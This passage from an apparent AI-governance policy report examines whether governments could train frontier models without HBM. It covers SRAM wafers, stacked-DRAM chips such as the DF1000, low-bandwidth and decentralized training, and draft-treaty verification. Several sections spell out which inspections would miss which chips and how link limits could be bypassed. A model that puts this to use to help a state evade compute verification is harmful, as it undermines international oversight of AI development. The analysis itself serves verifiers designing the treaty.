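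The chip is designed to generate text quickly. In a test by Artificial Analysis, a benchmarking firm, Nvidia's system generated 3,431 tokens per second with a 31-billion-parameter model, about four times as many as the next fastest service. Nvidia's system had an advantage, because it handled one request at a time while the others were serving the public.

Small SRAM chips are badly suited to holding a model during training. The 16 TB needed for a trillion parameters would fill 32,000 Groq chips, or 125 racks. In 8-bit arithmetic, those racks would be as fast as 20,000 H100s, but a run of 10^24 FLOP needs only 234 H100s. A government would have to buy about 85 times the computing power it needed just to store the model, not counting activations. It would also have to connect all 32,000 chips, while the systems Nvidia describes have somewhat more than 1,000.

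Moving the optimizer state and the 32-bit copy of the weights into attached DRAM would leave 4 bytes per parameter on the chips, cutting the number of chips needed from 32,000 to 8,000. Streaming the weights as well would cut it much further. Groq chips have faster links than a Cerebras wafer, at about 1.2 TB/s per chip, according to Xie and colleagues. But supplying just 100 chips at full speed would take 120 TB/s of DRAM bandwidth, as much as 39 of the LPDDR6 memory systems that Cadence has designed. A machine with that much DRAM bandwidth would be an LPDDR accelerator with an unusually large amount of SRAM.

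The start-up d-Matrix has built something close to this. Its Corsair card, announced in 2024, combines 2 GB of SRAM with up to 256 GB of LPDDR5. The data stored while training a trillion parameters would fill the SRAM of 8,000 cards but the LPDDR of only 63. d-Matrix sells the card for inference, and a project that trained on it would have to move most of its data at LPDDR speed. The company's next design, according to a headline in Tom's Hardware, stacks the accelerator directly on custom DRAM and reaches 100 TB/s per card.

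### Generating text for reinforcement learning

SRAM chips are much better suited to the generation part of reinforcement learning. Generating text for a single user uses only 0.3 percent of an H100's peak speed, but could in theory keep a Cerebras wafer running at full speed.

Generation also needs much less memory than training, because the chips store only the key-value cache and low-precision weights. In *How we deploy Trillion-parameter frontier models on Cerebras*, Chieng (2026) calculates how many wafers are needed for Kimi K3, a model with 3 trillion parameters and 93 layers. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take 1.5 TB, or about 16 GB per layer. In 69 of the layers, the cache doesn't grow with the length of the text, so two of these layers fit on one wafer. The other 24 layers need a wafer each to leave room for the cache, which brings the total to 35 + 24 = 59 wafers.

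Xie and colleagues estimate that a model with 1.6 trillion parameters would need about 40 systems to handle 256 long requests at once, drawing about 1 megawatt. If each request received 1,000 tokens per second, and each token took as much computation as in DeepSeek-V3 (about 74 billion FLOP), these systems could do 10^23 FLOP of generation in about 60 days. The same work would take roughly 180 H100s by the earlier estimate, which would cost about $5.5 million instead of $20 million.

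The wafers' advantage is the speed of each attempt. Xie and colleagues expect a CS-3 to give each user about 2,000 tokens per second on leading models, compared with a realistic 100 on Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs. At those speeds, an attempt of 100,000 tokens would take 50 seconds instead of 17 minutes. A model usually has to finish an attempt before anyone can grade it, so a project that trains on long tasks could fit in many more rounds of training in the same time.

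Qualcomm's *HBC vs HBM vs SRAM* argues that SRAM-only chips work well for the fixed part of a model but poorly for attention, because the cache keeps growing. Qualcomm sells a competing design, but Cerebras's own plans are consistent with this argument. In July, AMD (2026) announced a system that combines its GPUs with Cerebras wafers and uses the wafers to generate the tokens. The AMD GPUs contain HBM, so a check for HBM would find them but miss the wafers.

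### Tesla's Dojo

Cerebras and Groq chips now mostly run trained models, but Tesla designed Dojo, an SRAM machine, specifically to train its self-driving software on video from its cars. Dojo's D1 chip, made on TSMC's 7-nanometer process, had about 440 MB of SRAM and no DRAM of its own. Tesla joined 25 of these chips into a tile that had 11 GB of SRAM, ran at about 9 PFLOP/s and drew 15 kilowatts.

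Dojo did use HBM, though. Tesla put it on separate interface cards, which sat at the edges of the tiles and fed data to the chips. The full system that Tesla presented in 2022 was to have 1.3 TB of SRAM and 13 TB of high-bandwidth DRAM for 1.1 EFLOP/s. H100s with the same total speed would have about 89 TB of HBM. An inspector would have found HBM in a Dojo cluster, but if he had used the H100's ratio of HBM to computing power, he would have underestimated the cluster's computing power by a factor of about seven.

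Elon Musk shut Dojo down in August 2025, calling the second version an evolutionary dead end, and Tesla turned to other companies' chips and a new design of its own. In January 2026 he said that work on a third version would resume. Dojo's failure is weak evidence against SRAM for training, since Tesla could buy as many Nvidia chips as it could afford. But it shows that a rich company with good engineers can spend years on such a machine without building one it prefers to GPUs.

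### How much of a frontier run each design could carry

The estimates below assume 100 days at 50 percent utilization. The Groq figures use 8-bit arithmetic, which is generous because some training calculations need higher precision.

| | Run of 10^24 FLOP | Run of 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| H100 | 234 chips | 234,000 chips |
| WSE-3 | 15 wafers | 14,800 wafers |
| WSE-3 Turbo | 8 wafers | 7,400 wafers |
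| Groq chips, for the arithmetic | 190 chips | 190,000 chips |
| Groq chips, to hold a trillion-parameter model in SRAM | 32,000 chips | 32,000 chips |

Cerebras wafers could almost certainly handle the whole smaller run. Fifteen WSE-3s would cost about $7.5 million and draw about 370 kilowatts, compared with $7 million and 160 kilowatts for the H100s. Jais 2, which was trained on the older wafer, came within a tenth of this amount of training. The estimate is much less certain for a mixture-of-experts model, which could need hundreds of wafers, either because the link is too slow or because the developers keep the whole model in SRAM.

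For the larger run, weight streaming would stop working well long before 14,800 wafers. Tithi and colleagues assume batches of about 34 million tokens for GPT-4. At 69,000 tokens per wafer, one batch could keep only about 480 WSE-3s busy, which would do about 3×10^25 FLOP in 100 days. A government could use larger batches, but beyond some size, increasing the batch adds little to what the model learns. It could also keep the weights in SRAM and pass activations between wafers, as Cerebras does for inference. The 14,800 wafers would have plenty of SRAM (650 TB), but nobody seems to have published a large pretraining run that works this way. A full run of 10^27 FLOP on wafers is therefore possible but unproven.

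Groq chips are a poor choice for pretraining at the smaller scale because buying enough of them to hold the model would be expensive. At the larger scale, a government would need more chips than that anyway, so the main doubts are about software and the connections between chips. Nvidia sells the chips for inference, and there seems to be no published case of anyone training a large model on them.

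Both designs could very probably handle text generation for reinforcement learning, even for a frontier model, because they already generate text commercially. An evader could then use its GDDR or LPDDR chips for the remaining work.

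## Deciding which stacked memories count as HBM

A Cerebras wafer contains no HBM, but several newer designs are harder to classify. Their DRAM sits directly on or under a processor, or in stacks as fast as HBM's, but it has another name or isn't packaged the way HBM usually is. Whether an inspector should call a cluster of such chips HBM-free depends on how the treaty defines HBM.

### How the new memories differ from HBM

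Because HBM uses stacked dies and an interposer, inspectors could look for it by counting finished stacks at the three HBM makers, watching packaging lines that use interposers (such as TSMC's CoWoS lines), or tracking the machines that stack DRAM.

HBM sits beside the processor, so its data must cross the processor's edges. The edges have room for a limited number of connections, and the circuits that drive them can use hundreds of watts, according to HotHardware. The start-up d-Matrix puts the practical limit at about 20 TB/s for a package with HBM4, according to ServeTheHome's *d-Matrix Raptor 3D-DRAM Accelerator for Generative Inference at Hot Chips 2026* (2026).

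Designers can avoid connecting memory through the processor's edges by putting the DRAM directly above or below it. The densest way to connect the two is hybrid bonding, in which the manufacturer polishes both dies flat and joins their copper contacts without solder. An engineer quoted by Semiconductor Digest says this allows thousands or even hundreds of thousands of connections per square millimeter. The data also travels a much shorter distance, which reduces the power needed. By d-Matrix's figures, moving 100 TB/s would take 1.9 kilowatts through HBM and about 0.3 kilowatts through a direct vertical connection.

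Heat limits how much DRAM can be stacked on a processor. DRAM cells leak charge, so the chip has to rewrite them regularly, and hot cells leak faster. d-Matrix's cells hold their data for 32 milliseconds at 85°C but only 4 milliseconds at 105°C. The company uses a single layer of DRAM, which it can keep below 100°C with liquid cooling. Memory stacked this way tends to be very fast but to hold little data.

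### SPHBM4

In July 2026 JEDEC, the industry body that writes memory standards, published a standard for Standard Package High Bandwidth Memory, or SPHBM4. It uses the same DRAM dies as HBM4 but a different base die at the bottom of the stack. This base die has 512 data lines instead of 2,048 and runs each four times as fast, so total bandwidth stays the same. With fewer lines, the contacts can be farther apart, and an ordinary organic substrate (the small circuit board inside most chip packages) can carry the lines without an interposer.

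SPHBM4 should be about as good for training as HBM4. A stack should match HBM4's bandwidth of about 2 TB/s and its maximum capacity, which StorageNewsletter's *JEDEC and Industry Leaders Collaborate to Release JESD270-4 HBM4 Standard* (2025) gives as 64 GB for 16 layers. JEDEC says the lines between the memory and the processor can be longer, so designers may be able to fit more stacks around each processor. The SPHBM4 standard sets no date for products, so their timing depends on the memory makers.

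Inspectors who watched only interposer packaging would miss SPHBM4. Inspectors would catch it by counting stacks at the memory factories, as long as they included SPHBM4 in the count, because manufacturers still have to stack HBM4 dies to make it. For the same reason, Shilov (2026), in *JEDEC releases new SPHBM4 standard to slash AI memory costs*, does not expect SPHBM4 to ease the DRAM shortage.

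### Qualcomm's HBC

High Bandwidth Compute (HBC), which Qualcomm (2026) announced in June, differs more from HBM. ABI Research's *Qualcomm Challenges HBM Dependence in AI Inference* describes a computing die directly beneath a stack of LPDDR, with through-silicon vias connecting them. The die does the calculations that need the most data, and a separate accelerator does the rest. According to Jon Peddie Research's *Qualcomm pushes compute next to memory*, the stack sits on an organic substrate, so Qualcomm needs no interposer.

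The first card with HBC is the AI250. Qualcomm's *AI250* lists 768 GB of memory and 133 TB/s of "effective" bandwidth per card, about 40 times the bandwidth of an H100. Qualcomm expects to send out samples in mid-2027. The AI300, which uses a second generation of HBC, should follow in 2028 with 54 times the AI200's bandwidth, or about 400 TB/s. Qualcomm's website already marks both cards as "active", so the same label on the AI200 isn't evidence that customers have received it.

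Qualcomm presents both cards as inference products and doesn't claim they can train models. Pretraining depends mainly on arithmetic speed, for which Qualcomm has given no figure. Reinforcement learning also involves generating text, which depends more on memory bandwidth. By bandwidth alone, three AI250 cards could replace the 110 H100s in the earlier text-generation example, but each card would have to sustain about 4,000 TFLOP/s, and it may be far slower than that.

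Counting HBM stacks would miss Qualcomm's AI250, because its DRAM is LPDDR. Monitoring interposers would miss it too. Tracking DRAM-stacking equipment should catch it, because the LPDDR dies need vias through them. The companies backing Qualcomm's plans include Micron, the Taiwanese DRAM maker Nanya and SK hynix's American arm. Micron and SK hynix also make HBM, so if either makes the stacks, inspectors may already be in the right factory.

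### DRAM bonded to the processor

PieceMakers, a Taiwanese memory designer backed by Nanya, fuses a DRAM stack to the processor by hybrid bonding. It plans to ship the memory in 2027 for inference in edge devices, such as PCs and robots that run AI outside a data center (Downing, 2026, *Piecemakers bets edge AI devices will diverge from reliance on HBM*). In 2024 it promoted an earlier product as faster than HBM, though *PieceMakers HBLL RAM* (Ting, 2024) describes customers exploring a low-density version, which suggests a small capacity. TrendForce reported in July that Nanya was also aiming at edge devices, and that HBM remained essential for training.

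d-Matrix's next card, Raptor, puts a processor made by TSMC on top of one layer of DRAM. It has about 100 TB/s of bandwidth but only 32 GB of capacity, so a trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter would fill 500 cards. HotHardware considers it unsuited to training frontier models, which d-Matrix doesn't intend it for. Raptor is the hardest of these designs for a memory check to find. It contains no HBM, interposer or stack of DRAM dies, and d-Matrix describes the method of joining the two dies as cheap and already common.

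### Chinese chips on older processes

China has the strongest reason to bond DRAM to processors, because US export controls restrict its access to both HBM and the newest logic processes. In November 2025 Wei Shaojun, vice-president of the China Semiconductor Industry Association, proposed bonding 18-nanometer DRAM to processors made on a 14-nanometer process, several generations behind the H100's. According to TrendForce, he argued that the result could approach Nvidia's 4-nanometer training chips. *China's hybrid-bonded AI accelerators could rival Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs*, in Tom's Hardware, called the idea hypothetical and said there was no evidence that anyone could build such a chip.

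Eight months later, Wei's own company, Dongfang Suanxin, unveiled one. The DF1000 does 520 TFLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic and has 6.4 TB/s of memory bandwidth, according to the company's specifications in TrendForce's *China's Dongfang Suanxin Unveils HBM-Free 14nm AI Chip* (2026). Its links to other chips run at 900 GB/s, the same speed as the H100's. The company says its whole supply chain is Chinese and it expects shipments by the end of 2026. *China Develops Its First 3.5D "Infinity Chiplet" & 3D DRAM Tech* (2026) described the chip as already shipping in July, but the company's date seems more reliable.

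Dongfang Suanxin claims that the DF1000 can train models, and it offers software for training large ones across many chips, though Electronics For You notes that the chip trains more slowly than current high-end accelerators. Its roofline corner is at 81 FLOP per byte, against 295 for the H100, so arithmetic would limit it more often than memory bandwidth would. At 50 percent utilization, a run of 10^24 FLOP in 100 days would take about 445 DF1000s, roughly twice the number of H100s needed. The company doesn't appear to have announced the chip's memory capacity, which could change this estimate. If each chip held less than about 36 GB, 445 of them couldn't store a trillion-parameter model at 16 bytes per parameter, and the project would have to buy more chips or store some of the data elsewhere.

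The company plans to release a DF2000 with 1,000 TFLOP/s and 15 TB/s at the end of 2026 and a chip twice as fast a year later. Wei is more cautious, and has said that stacking silicon layers often lowers yield and that the lack of advanced processes ultimately limits what Chinese chips can do.

Other Chinese companies are working on similar designs. Shanghai's Guangyu Xinchen says its stacked chips for edge devices have reached mass production (Hsiao 2026, *China-based Guangyu Xinchen says 3D-stacked edge AI chip has entered mass-production deployment*). Qianhe Yibang has working samples of a chip with four layers of DRAM, according to Leiphone's *谦合益邦打造全球首款4层3D DRAM存算一体芯片*. More layers would ease the capacity problem if the company can keep them cool.

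For a verifier, the DF1000 is the most worrying of these chips because it can be made without the three HBM makers or TSMC. Koopmanschap and Barten propose tracking new chips through those firms and ASML. For the DF1000, only ASML would be left to track, and Chinese factories already own many ASML machines. Inspectors would have to track hybrid-bonding equipment, which, according to AI Frontiers, the US controls of December 2024 didn't cover.

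Tracking only hybrid bonding equipment would miss ordinary HBM. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *SK hynix pushes hybrid bonding HBM5 as AI memory hits 775-micron ceiling* (2026) indicates that SK hynix is putting off hybrid bonding until HBM5, so today's stacks come from other machines. Makers of camera sensors and flash memory also use hybrid bonding, so inspectors would have to rule out many innocent buyers.

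Intel and Saimemory, a subsidiary of Japan's SoftBank, are developing a memory module called Z-Angle Memory, or HB3DM, that would compete with HBM. TrendForce gives its expected bandwidth as 5.3 TB/s, more than twice that of an HBM4 stack, and its capacity as about 10 GB. The module has eight DRAM layers and a logic layer, all hybrid-bonded. The partners plan prototypes by 2027 and mass production in 2029.

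The last column of the table shows which of three inspections would still catch each memory: counting stacks at the HBM makers, monitoring interposer packaging, and monitoring stacking equipment.

| Memory | Bandwidth | Capacity | Availability | Training claimed? | Caught by |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPHBM4 | About 2 TB/s per stack | Up to 64 GB per stack | Standard published July 2026 | Same use as HBM4 | Stack count, stacking equipment |
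| HBC in the AI250 | 133 TB/s per card | 768 GB per card | Samples in mid-2027 | No | Stacking equipment |
| HBC in the AI300 | About 400 TB/s per card | Not announced | Samples in 2028 | No | Stacking equipment |
| PieceMakers' bonded DRAM | Not announced | Not announced | 2027 | No | Hybrid-bonding equipment |
| Raptor | About 100 TB/s per card | 32 GB per card | Presented August 2026 | No | None |
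| DF1000 | 6.4 TB/s per chip | Not announced | End of 2026 | Yes | Hybrid-bonding equipment |
| HB3DM | 5.3 TB/s per module | About 10 GB per module | Mass production in 2029 | No | Hybrid-bonding equipment |

Monitoring interposers would detect none of them. It might detect later chips from Dongfang Suanxin, which plans to put several bonded stacks in one package, since engineers often use an interposer for that.

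### Defining HBM by name

A treaty could define HBM as memory that follows JEDEC's HBM standards. This definition is easy to apply because manufacturers state which standard a product follows, so nobody has to measure anything.

SPHBM4 is the borderline case because JEDEC put "High Bandwidth Memory" in its name but gave it a separate standard, JESD330-4, while HBM4 is JESD270-4. A treaty that listed only JESD270-4 would exclude SPHBM4, and one that used only the term "HBM" would leave SPHBM4's status open to dispute. Drafters can fix this by listing both standards, but that wouldn't cover memories that follow no JEDEC standard, such as HB3DM or the DRAM in the DF1000. A government could also order stacks that differ slightly from the standard and deny that they are HBM.

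### Defining HBM by measured bandwidth

US export rules, written by the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, already define HBM by its bandwidth divided by the area of its package or stack. Under *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), any DRAM above 2 GB/s per square millimeter counts as HBM, whether or not it follows a JEDEC standard. HB3DM would reach about 31 GB/s per square millimeter. An SPHBM4 stack would qualify even in a package as large as an H100's processor die.

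A treaty that identifies HBM by bandwidth per square millimeter has to specify which area to count. d-Matrix credits Raptor with 32.6 GB/s per square millimeter and HBM4 products with only about 1.5, which would put HBM4 below the US limit. d-Matrix probably adds up the area of every layer in the stack, while the US rule uses the area the stack covers.

Qualcomm's HBC is a borderline case for a bandwidth test. In HBM, nearly all the data that leaves the DRAM also leaves the stack, so an inspector would get about the same result measuring at either point. In HBC, a computing die under the DRAM uses most of the data inside the stack and sends out only the results. Qualcomm says this is why HBC is not just customized HBM. HBC's bandwidth might fall below the limit if measured at the stack's outside connections, even though the DRAM supplies many times more to the computing die. A treaty should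 therefore measure the bandwidth between the DRAM and whatever circuit first uses the data.

The US definition also exempts packages that combine HBM with a processor if their main function is processing. This makes sense in export control, where other rules cover such processors, but a memory check with the same exemption would miss the DF1000 and Raptor, and possibly HBC. AI Frontiers reports that in late 2024 and early 2025, several Taiwanese companies used this exemption to export Samsung HBM to China, attaching it loosely to very simple processors so that buyers could remove it.

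Another option is to measure each chip's total memory bandwidth. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) did this in a January rule on exports to China, with a limit of 6,500 GB/s that happens to be just above the DF1000's claimed 6,400 GB/s. Total bandwidth is easier to check on a finished chip, because an inspector can run a program that reads the memory as fast as possible. But a manufacturer can stay under a limit on the total by making more, smaller chips. A limit on bandwidth per area is harder to evade this way, but it would also cover edge chips like those from Guangyu Xinchen, which hardly matter for training.

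The best definition probably combines the two, counting any DRAM above a certain bandwidth per area as HBM and exempting packages whose total bandwidth is very low. It could list the JEDEC standards as examples, so that nobody has to measure ordinary HBM. The definition would bring the DF1000, Raptor and HBC under the treaty. But inspectors would then have to visit factories beyond those of the three HBM makers, including Chinese ones that bond DRAM to processors, and would lose part of the advantage of tracking HBM.

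## Linking many small-memory chips into one training cluster

A government that trains without HBM will usually need more chips, and those chips have to exchange data throughout the run. Chips with less memory need results from other chips more often, because each holds a smaller piece of the model. A cluster with enough FLOP/s and memory can still spend most of its time waiting for data to travel between chips.

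### Three ways to split a model

Developers divide training among chips in three ways, and large runs usually combine them.

- Splitting by data (data parallelism) gives each chip, or group of chips, a full copy of the model and a different part of the text. The copies add up their gradients before each update so that they stay identical.
- Splitting by layer (pipeline parallelism) gives each chip some of the layers. A chip sends its activations to the chip with the next layers, which sends gradients back on the backward pass.
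- Splitting within layers (tensor parallelism) cuts the matrices of every layer into slices. Each chip computes only part of each result, so the chips have to combine their partial results several times per layer.

To compare the traffic, consider one layer of a standard model that represents each token with 10,000 numbers. It has about 12 × 10,000² = 1.2 billion parameters. At 2 bytes per number, the activations for 10,000 tokens take up 200 MB and the layer's gradients take up 2.4 GB. When N chips each hold S bytes of numbers and all need the sum, each chip sends 2S(N − 1)/N bytes, half while adding the numbers and half while sharing the total.

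| Split | What the chips exchange | Data each chip sends for this layer |
|---|---|---|
| By data | Gradients, once per step | Up to 4.8 GB per step, however many tokens the step covers |
| By layer | Activations forward, gradients back | 0.4 GB per 10,000 tokens, only where the next layer is on another chip |
| Within layers | Partial results, twice forward and twice back | 1.4 GB per 10,000 tokens with 8 chips, 1.55 GB with 32 |

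Splitting by data needs little communication per token when each copy of the model processes a lot of text between updates. When Luo and colleagues trained Puro-2B on 24 RTX 5090s, each copy processed about 520,000 tokens per step, so 4.8 GB per step comes to less than 0.1 GB per 10,000 tokens. Developers can't keep enlarging the batch, though, because returns diminish harshly above a certain size, according to *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* by the research group Epoch AI. Splitting by data also requires enough memory for a full copy of the model, so developers with small-memory chips have to use the other two methods as well.

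### One layer on 8 accelerators and on 32 graphics cards

Suppose one team splits the computation within this layer across eight H100s in a single server, connected by NVLink at 450 GB/s in each direction. Another team splits the same layer across 32 RTX 5090s in four servers. Within each server, the cards communicate over PCIe at 64 GB/s in each direction. Each server has one 400-gigabit Ethernet connection, which carries 50 GB/s each way. The two systems have similar peak speeds, 7.9 PFLOP/s for the H100s and 6.7 PFLOP/s for the 5090s.

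Training on 10,000 tokens takes 6 × 1.2 billion × 10,000 = 72 trillion FLOP for this layer. On the gaming cards, the most efficient method is to add up the partial results within each server first, then between servers. With this method, each card sends 1.4 GB over PCIe and each server sends 1.2 GB over Ethernet.

| | 8 H100s | 32 RTX 5090s |
|---|---|---|
| Computing | 9.1 ms | 10.7 ms |
| Exchanging data inside servers | 3.1 ms | 21.9 ms |
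| Exchanging data between servers | None | 24 ms |
| Total | 12.2 ms | 56.6 ms |
| Share of time spent computing | 75% | 19% |

The gaming cards take almost five times as long as the H100s, although they have 85 percent of the H100s' peak speed. In practice, links run slower than their rated speeds. Luo and colleagues measured about 20 GB/s per card when 24 cards in three servers added up numbers over a 400-gigabit network. At that speed, the 32 cards would spend 78 ms exchanging data, leaving only 12 percent of their time for computing.

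The second team would do much better by splitting by layer. At 16 bytes per parameter, a whole layer takes 19 GB and fits on one card, so the 32 cards could hold 32 consecutive layers. Each card would compute for 344 ms per 10,000 tokens and spend 6 to 8 ms sending data, about 2 percent of its time. However, cards at the end of the chain would wait at the start of each step, and the first card would have to store activations for every batch in progress until the backward pass returns. MEPipe, by Sun and colleagues, reduces this storage and trained Llama models 1.35 times as fast on average as earlier ways of scheduling the work.

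Some layers are too big for one card. A trillion-parameter model with 100 layers has 10 billion parameters per layer, which take up 160 GB during training, so a team would have to split each layer across at least five RTX 5090s. Communication takes a smaller share of the time in wider layers, because arithmetic grows with the square of a layer's width while activations grow only in proportion to it. Eight cards in one server would compute for 36 microseconds per token and exchange data for 6 microseconds at datasheet speed, or 15 at the speed Luo and colleagues measured. They would be computing 71 to 85 percent of the time. Mixture-of-experts models do much less arithmetic per token, so they gain less from wide layers.

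### Measured losses without fast links

Published runs on gaming cards avoid splitting individual layers across cards. Sun and colleagues consider such splitting practical only with links like NVLink. Luo and colleagues split the training of Puro-2B only by data and by layer. On 24 cards they ran 12 copies of the model with two cards each, and on 96 cards they ran 24 copies with four cards each. Four times as many cards trained only 3.2 times as fast because utilization fell, which the team attributes partly to the exchange of gradients.

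When software works around slow links, training slows by less than the difference in link speed suggests. RoundPipe, the fine-tuning program by Luo and colleagues, reached at least three-quarters of the A800s' speed on RTX 4090s, although the 4090s communicated at 32 GB/s and the A800s at 200 GB/s. Slow links also hold back slower processors less than fast ones. In single-card tests by Schultheis and Alistarh, the RTX 5060 Ti generally reached slightly higher utilization than the RTX 4090, because it has about a third of the arithmetic speed but the same PCIe bandwidth.

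These results cover at most 96 cards, but the smaller reference run would need about 1,100. If those 1,100 cards held two copies of a trillion-parameter model, each server would send about 32 GB of gradients per step, which would take 0.64 seconds over its Ethernet link. That is about 3 percent of the length of a DeepSeek-V3 training step. Exchanging gradients between the copies would therefore add little time, and the traffic within each copy would matter more.

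### Synchronizing less often

Developers can also let the copies drift apart for a while. Google DeepMind researchers introduced DiLoCo (Distributed Low-Communication training) in 2023. Each copy trains alone on its own text for H steps. It then subtracts its new weights from the weights it started with, and the copies average the differences:

Δ = average over all copies of (old weights − new weights)

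Every copy uses a second optimizer to apply Δ to the old weights, then starts the next round from the result. The method divides the total traffic by H, but the copies still send it all at once. A later version, Streaming DiLoCo, divides the model into parts and synchronizes a different part at each step while the chips keep computing.

Douillard, Rush and colleagues (2026) ran the most thorough test, in *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training*. They divided the model into 24 parts and synchronized one part per step, so each part was up to 24 steps out of date. A program on ordinary processors merged updates from whichever copies of the model had sent them, so a failed copy didn't stop the others. Douillard (2026), in *Decoupled DiLoCo*, reports that eight data centers would need 0.84 gigabits per second this way and 198 with ordinary splitting by data. Those figures are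 simulated, but the team also trained a 12-billion-parameter model across four US regions over links of 2 to 5 gigabits per second.

Researchers disagree about how much extra computing it takes to train many copies of a model in parallel. According to Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025), a project that goes from one copy to eight needs 1.5 times as many FLOP for the same quality. If every further eightfold increase multiplies the FLOP by 1.5 again, 10,000 copies would need about six times as many as one copy.

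The DeepMind results look better than that. DiLoCo with eight copies matched ordinary training on benchmarks for models of up to 9 billion parameters. For a 2-billion-parameter model, increasing the training text from 260 billion to 1.3 trillion tokens raised the average text score by 2.7 points. Wasting a third of the computing should therefore lower the score by about 0.7 points, but DiLoCo scored 0.4 points higher than ordinary training. Differences this small could be chance, and the team saw slightly worse results with 16 copies. The largest run whose size the paper gives used about 3×10^22 FLOP, a thirtieth of the smaller reference run, so the loss at treaty-relevant scales is uncertain.

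Some projects go further and link chips over the internet. INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model from the company Prime Intellect, used about 6×10^22 FLOP. Its contributors trained for about 38 minutes at a time and then synchronized for 7, so they spent 16 percent of the run waiting. Epoch AI estimates that the largest such runs used up to 6×10^23 FLOP and judges the loss in model quality to be modest.

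### Epoch AI's analysis of decentralized training

Epoch AI considers frontier-scale training over the internet technically feasible but doubts that such projects can gather enough chips. With ordinary splitting by data, a home connection that uploads 60 megabits per second would need 5,000 years to train a model like DeepSeek-V3. Developers can combine DiLoCo with compression, which sends fewer bits per number or only the largest changes, and can send data while the chips compute. *Distributed Low-Communication Training with Decoupled Momentum Optimization* (2025) reports up to 3,000 times less traffic than ordinary splitting by data. Some of these methods reduce model quality, and developers haven't tried many of them together at scale.

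The computing power of decentralized runs has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for frontier runs. Epoch AI still doesn't expect decentralized projects to catch up this decade. One reason is that even at its peak speed, Folding@home, the largest volunteer computing project so far, would have performed only about 2×10^25 FLOP in 100 days.

This is reassuring about the larger reference run but not the smaller one. Epoch AI estimates that Templar, the largest active network it found, achieves 9×10^17 useful FLOP/s. At that speed, it would pass 10^24 FLOP in about 13 days.

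A large company or a state could lay its own cables instead. In its earlier article, Epoch AI designed a training run across 23 US sites with 10 gigawatts of power in total, connected by 4,800 km of optical fiber. Synchronizing at every step would lengthen the run by at most 5 percent, and the network would cost about $410 million, less than 1 percent of the cost of building the data centers. *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (2025) points out that governance has relied on training taking place in single large data centers, which are easy to detect. Spreading a project over many sites weakens that assumption even if all its chips have HBM.

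### What each site still has to do

DiLoCo reduces the traffic between sites, but each site must still hold a full copy of the model and train it in the ordinary way. In DeepMind's tests, each copy ran on its own group of Google's AI chips, which use HBM. A site would need 500 RTX 5090s for a trillion-parameter model, and would still have all the delays in the worked example.

Splitting a model by layer over the internet avoids this requirement. Pluralis Research compresses the activations up to 100-fold so that each participant holds only a few layers. It has trained an 8-billion-parameter model this way, which is far too small to tell whether the method would work for a frontier model.

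Under the draft treaty, groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents don't have to be declared. Sixteen H100s have 1.3 TB of memory, enough to train a model with 80 billion parameters at 16 bytes per parameter. Seventy-five RTX 5090s, which fall just under the same threshold, have 2.4 TB, enough for 150 billion parameters. A threshold that counts only FLOP/s therefore lets an undeclared group of gaming cards train a model almost twice as large as an undeclared group of H100s could. A limit on memory as well as FLOP/s would close this gap.

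Reinforcement learning is easier to spread across many machines, because the ones that generate the model's attempts at a task don't need to synchronize with one another. They receive the model's weights and send back text. Prime Intellect's INTELLECT-2 used this method to further train a 32-billion-parameter model, and its text-generating machines used four times as much computing power as the ones that updated the weights. Each text-generating machine still needed enough fast memory to run the model.

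### Limiting link speed as a control

If training needs fast links and inference doesn't, inspectors could slow a data center's links so that it could run AI models but not train them. Article VII of the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues would let the treaty body restrict bandwidth and delay between chips, or between chips and the data center's network, for this purpose. Each government would also have to list the interconnects of its declared clusters. According to the notes to the article, low-bandwidth cables would limit chips to inference under "the algorithms of 2025".

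Inspectors could divide a data center into groups of eight H100s and allow only slow links between groups, but the effect would depend on each group's memory as much as on the links. Eight H100s have 640 GB, which is enough to run a trillion-parameter model stored at 4 bits per parameter but enough to train only about 40 billion parameters at 16 bytes each. Eight RTX 5090s have only 256 GB, less than the 336 GB that DeepSeek-V3 takes at 4 bits per parameter, so the same limit on gaming cards would also slow permitted inference.

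Chips with LPDDR cause the opposite problem. Eight Crescent Islands with 480 GB each could hold 240 billion parameters during training, so a group allowed to run large models could also train fairly large ones. Inspectors would also have to count the server's ordinary memory, because programs such as MegaTrain can keep most of the model there.

The limit would also have to be very tight to stop DiLoCo. A group generating 100,000 tokens per second sends out about 3 megabits of text per second, while DeepMind's simulation needed 840 megabits per second between sites. A limit of 100 megabits per second would fall between the two, although loading a new model with 1 TB of weights would then take 22 hours. If a 3,000-fold reduction in traffic worked for the model in that simulation, training would need only 66 megabits per second and would fit under the limit. Larger models would need more, but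 inspectors would have to lower the limit as the algorithms improved.

The limit on link speed should be built into the hardware, because people can remove limits in software. Luo and colleagues more than doubled the speed of data exchange among 24 gaming cards by changing the driver, but they couldn't exceed the physical speed of PCIe. Physically slow cables and network ports would be harder to get around, as long as inspectors checked that nobody had replaced them. But inspectors can check only the sites they know about. At an undeclared site, the only limit would be the speed of the equipment the government had managed to buy.

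## Estimating the extra chips, money and energy

Slow memory, slow links and breakdowns all reduce the share of a chip's peak speed that training uses. An analyst who can estimate that share can work out from a chip's data sheet roughly how many chips a run would need, how much power they would draw and what they would cost. Dividing each result by the H100 figure gives the penalty for training without HBM.

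### The calculation

Chips = total FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilization × seconds)

Energy = chips × facility power per chip × hours

Cost = (chips × price per chip × share of the chip's life used up) + (energy × electricity price)

Penalty = result ÷ the same result for H100s

Facility power per chip is the chip's own power plus its share of the power used by the server, network and cooling. The price per chip also includes a share of the price of the server and network. If the hardware lasts five years, as Luo and colleagues assumed for their Puro-2B cluster, a 100-day run accounts for 5.5 percent of the purchase price. A government that had to destroy or abandon its cluster after one run would lose the whole purchase price. The estimates below assume electricity at $0.10 per kilowatt-hour.

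Utilization comes from a measured training speed:

Utilization = tokens per second per chip × FLOP per token ÷ peak FLOP/s

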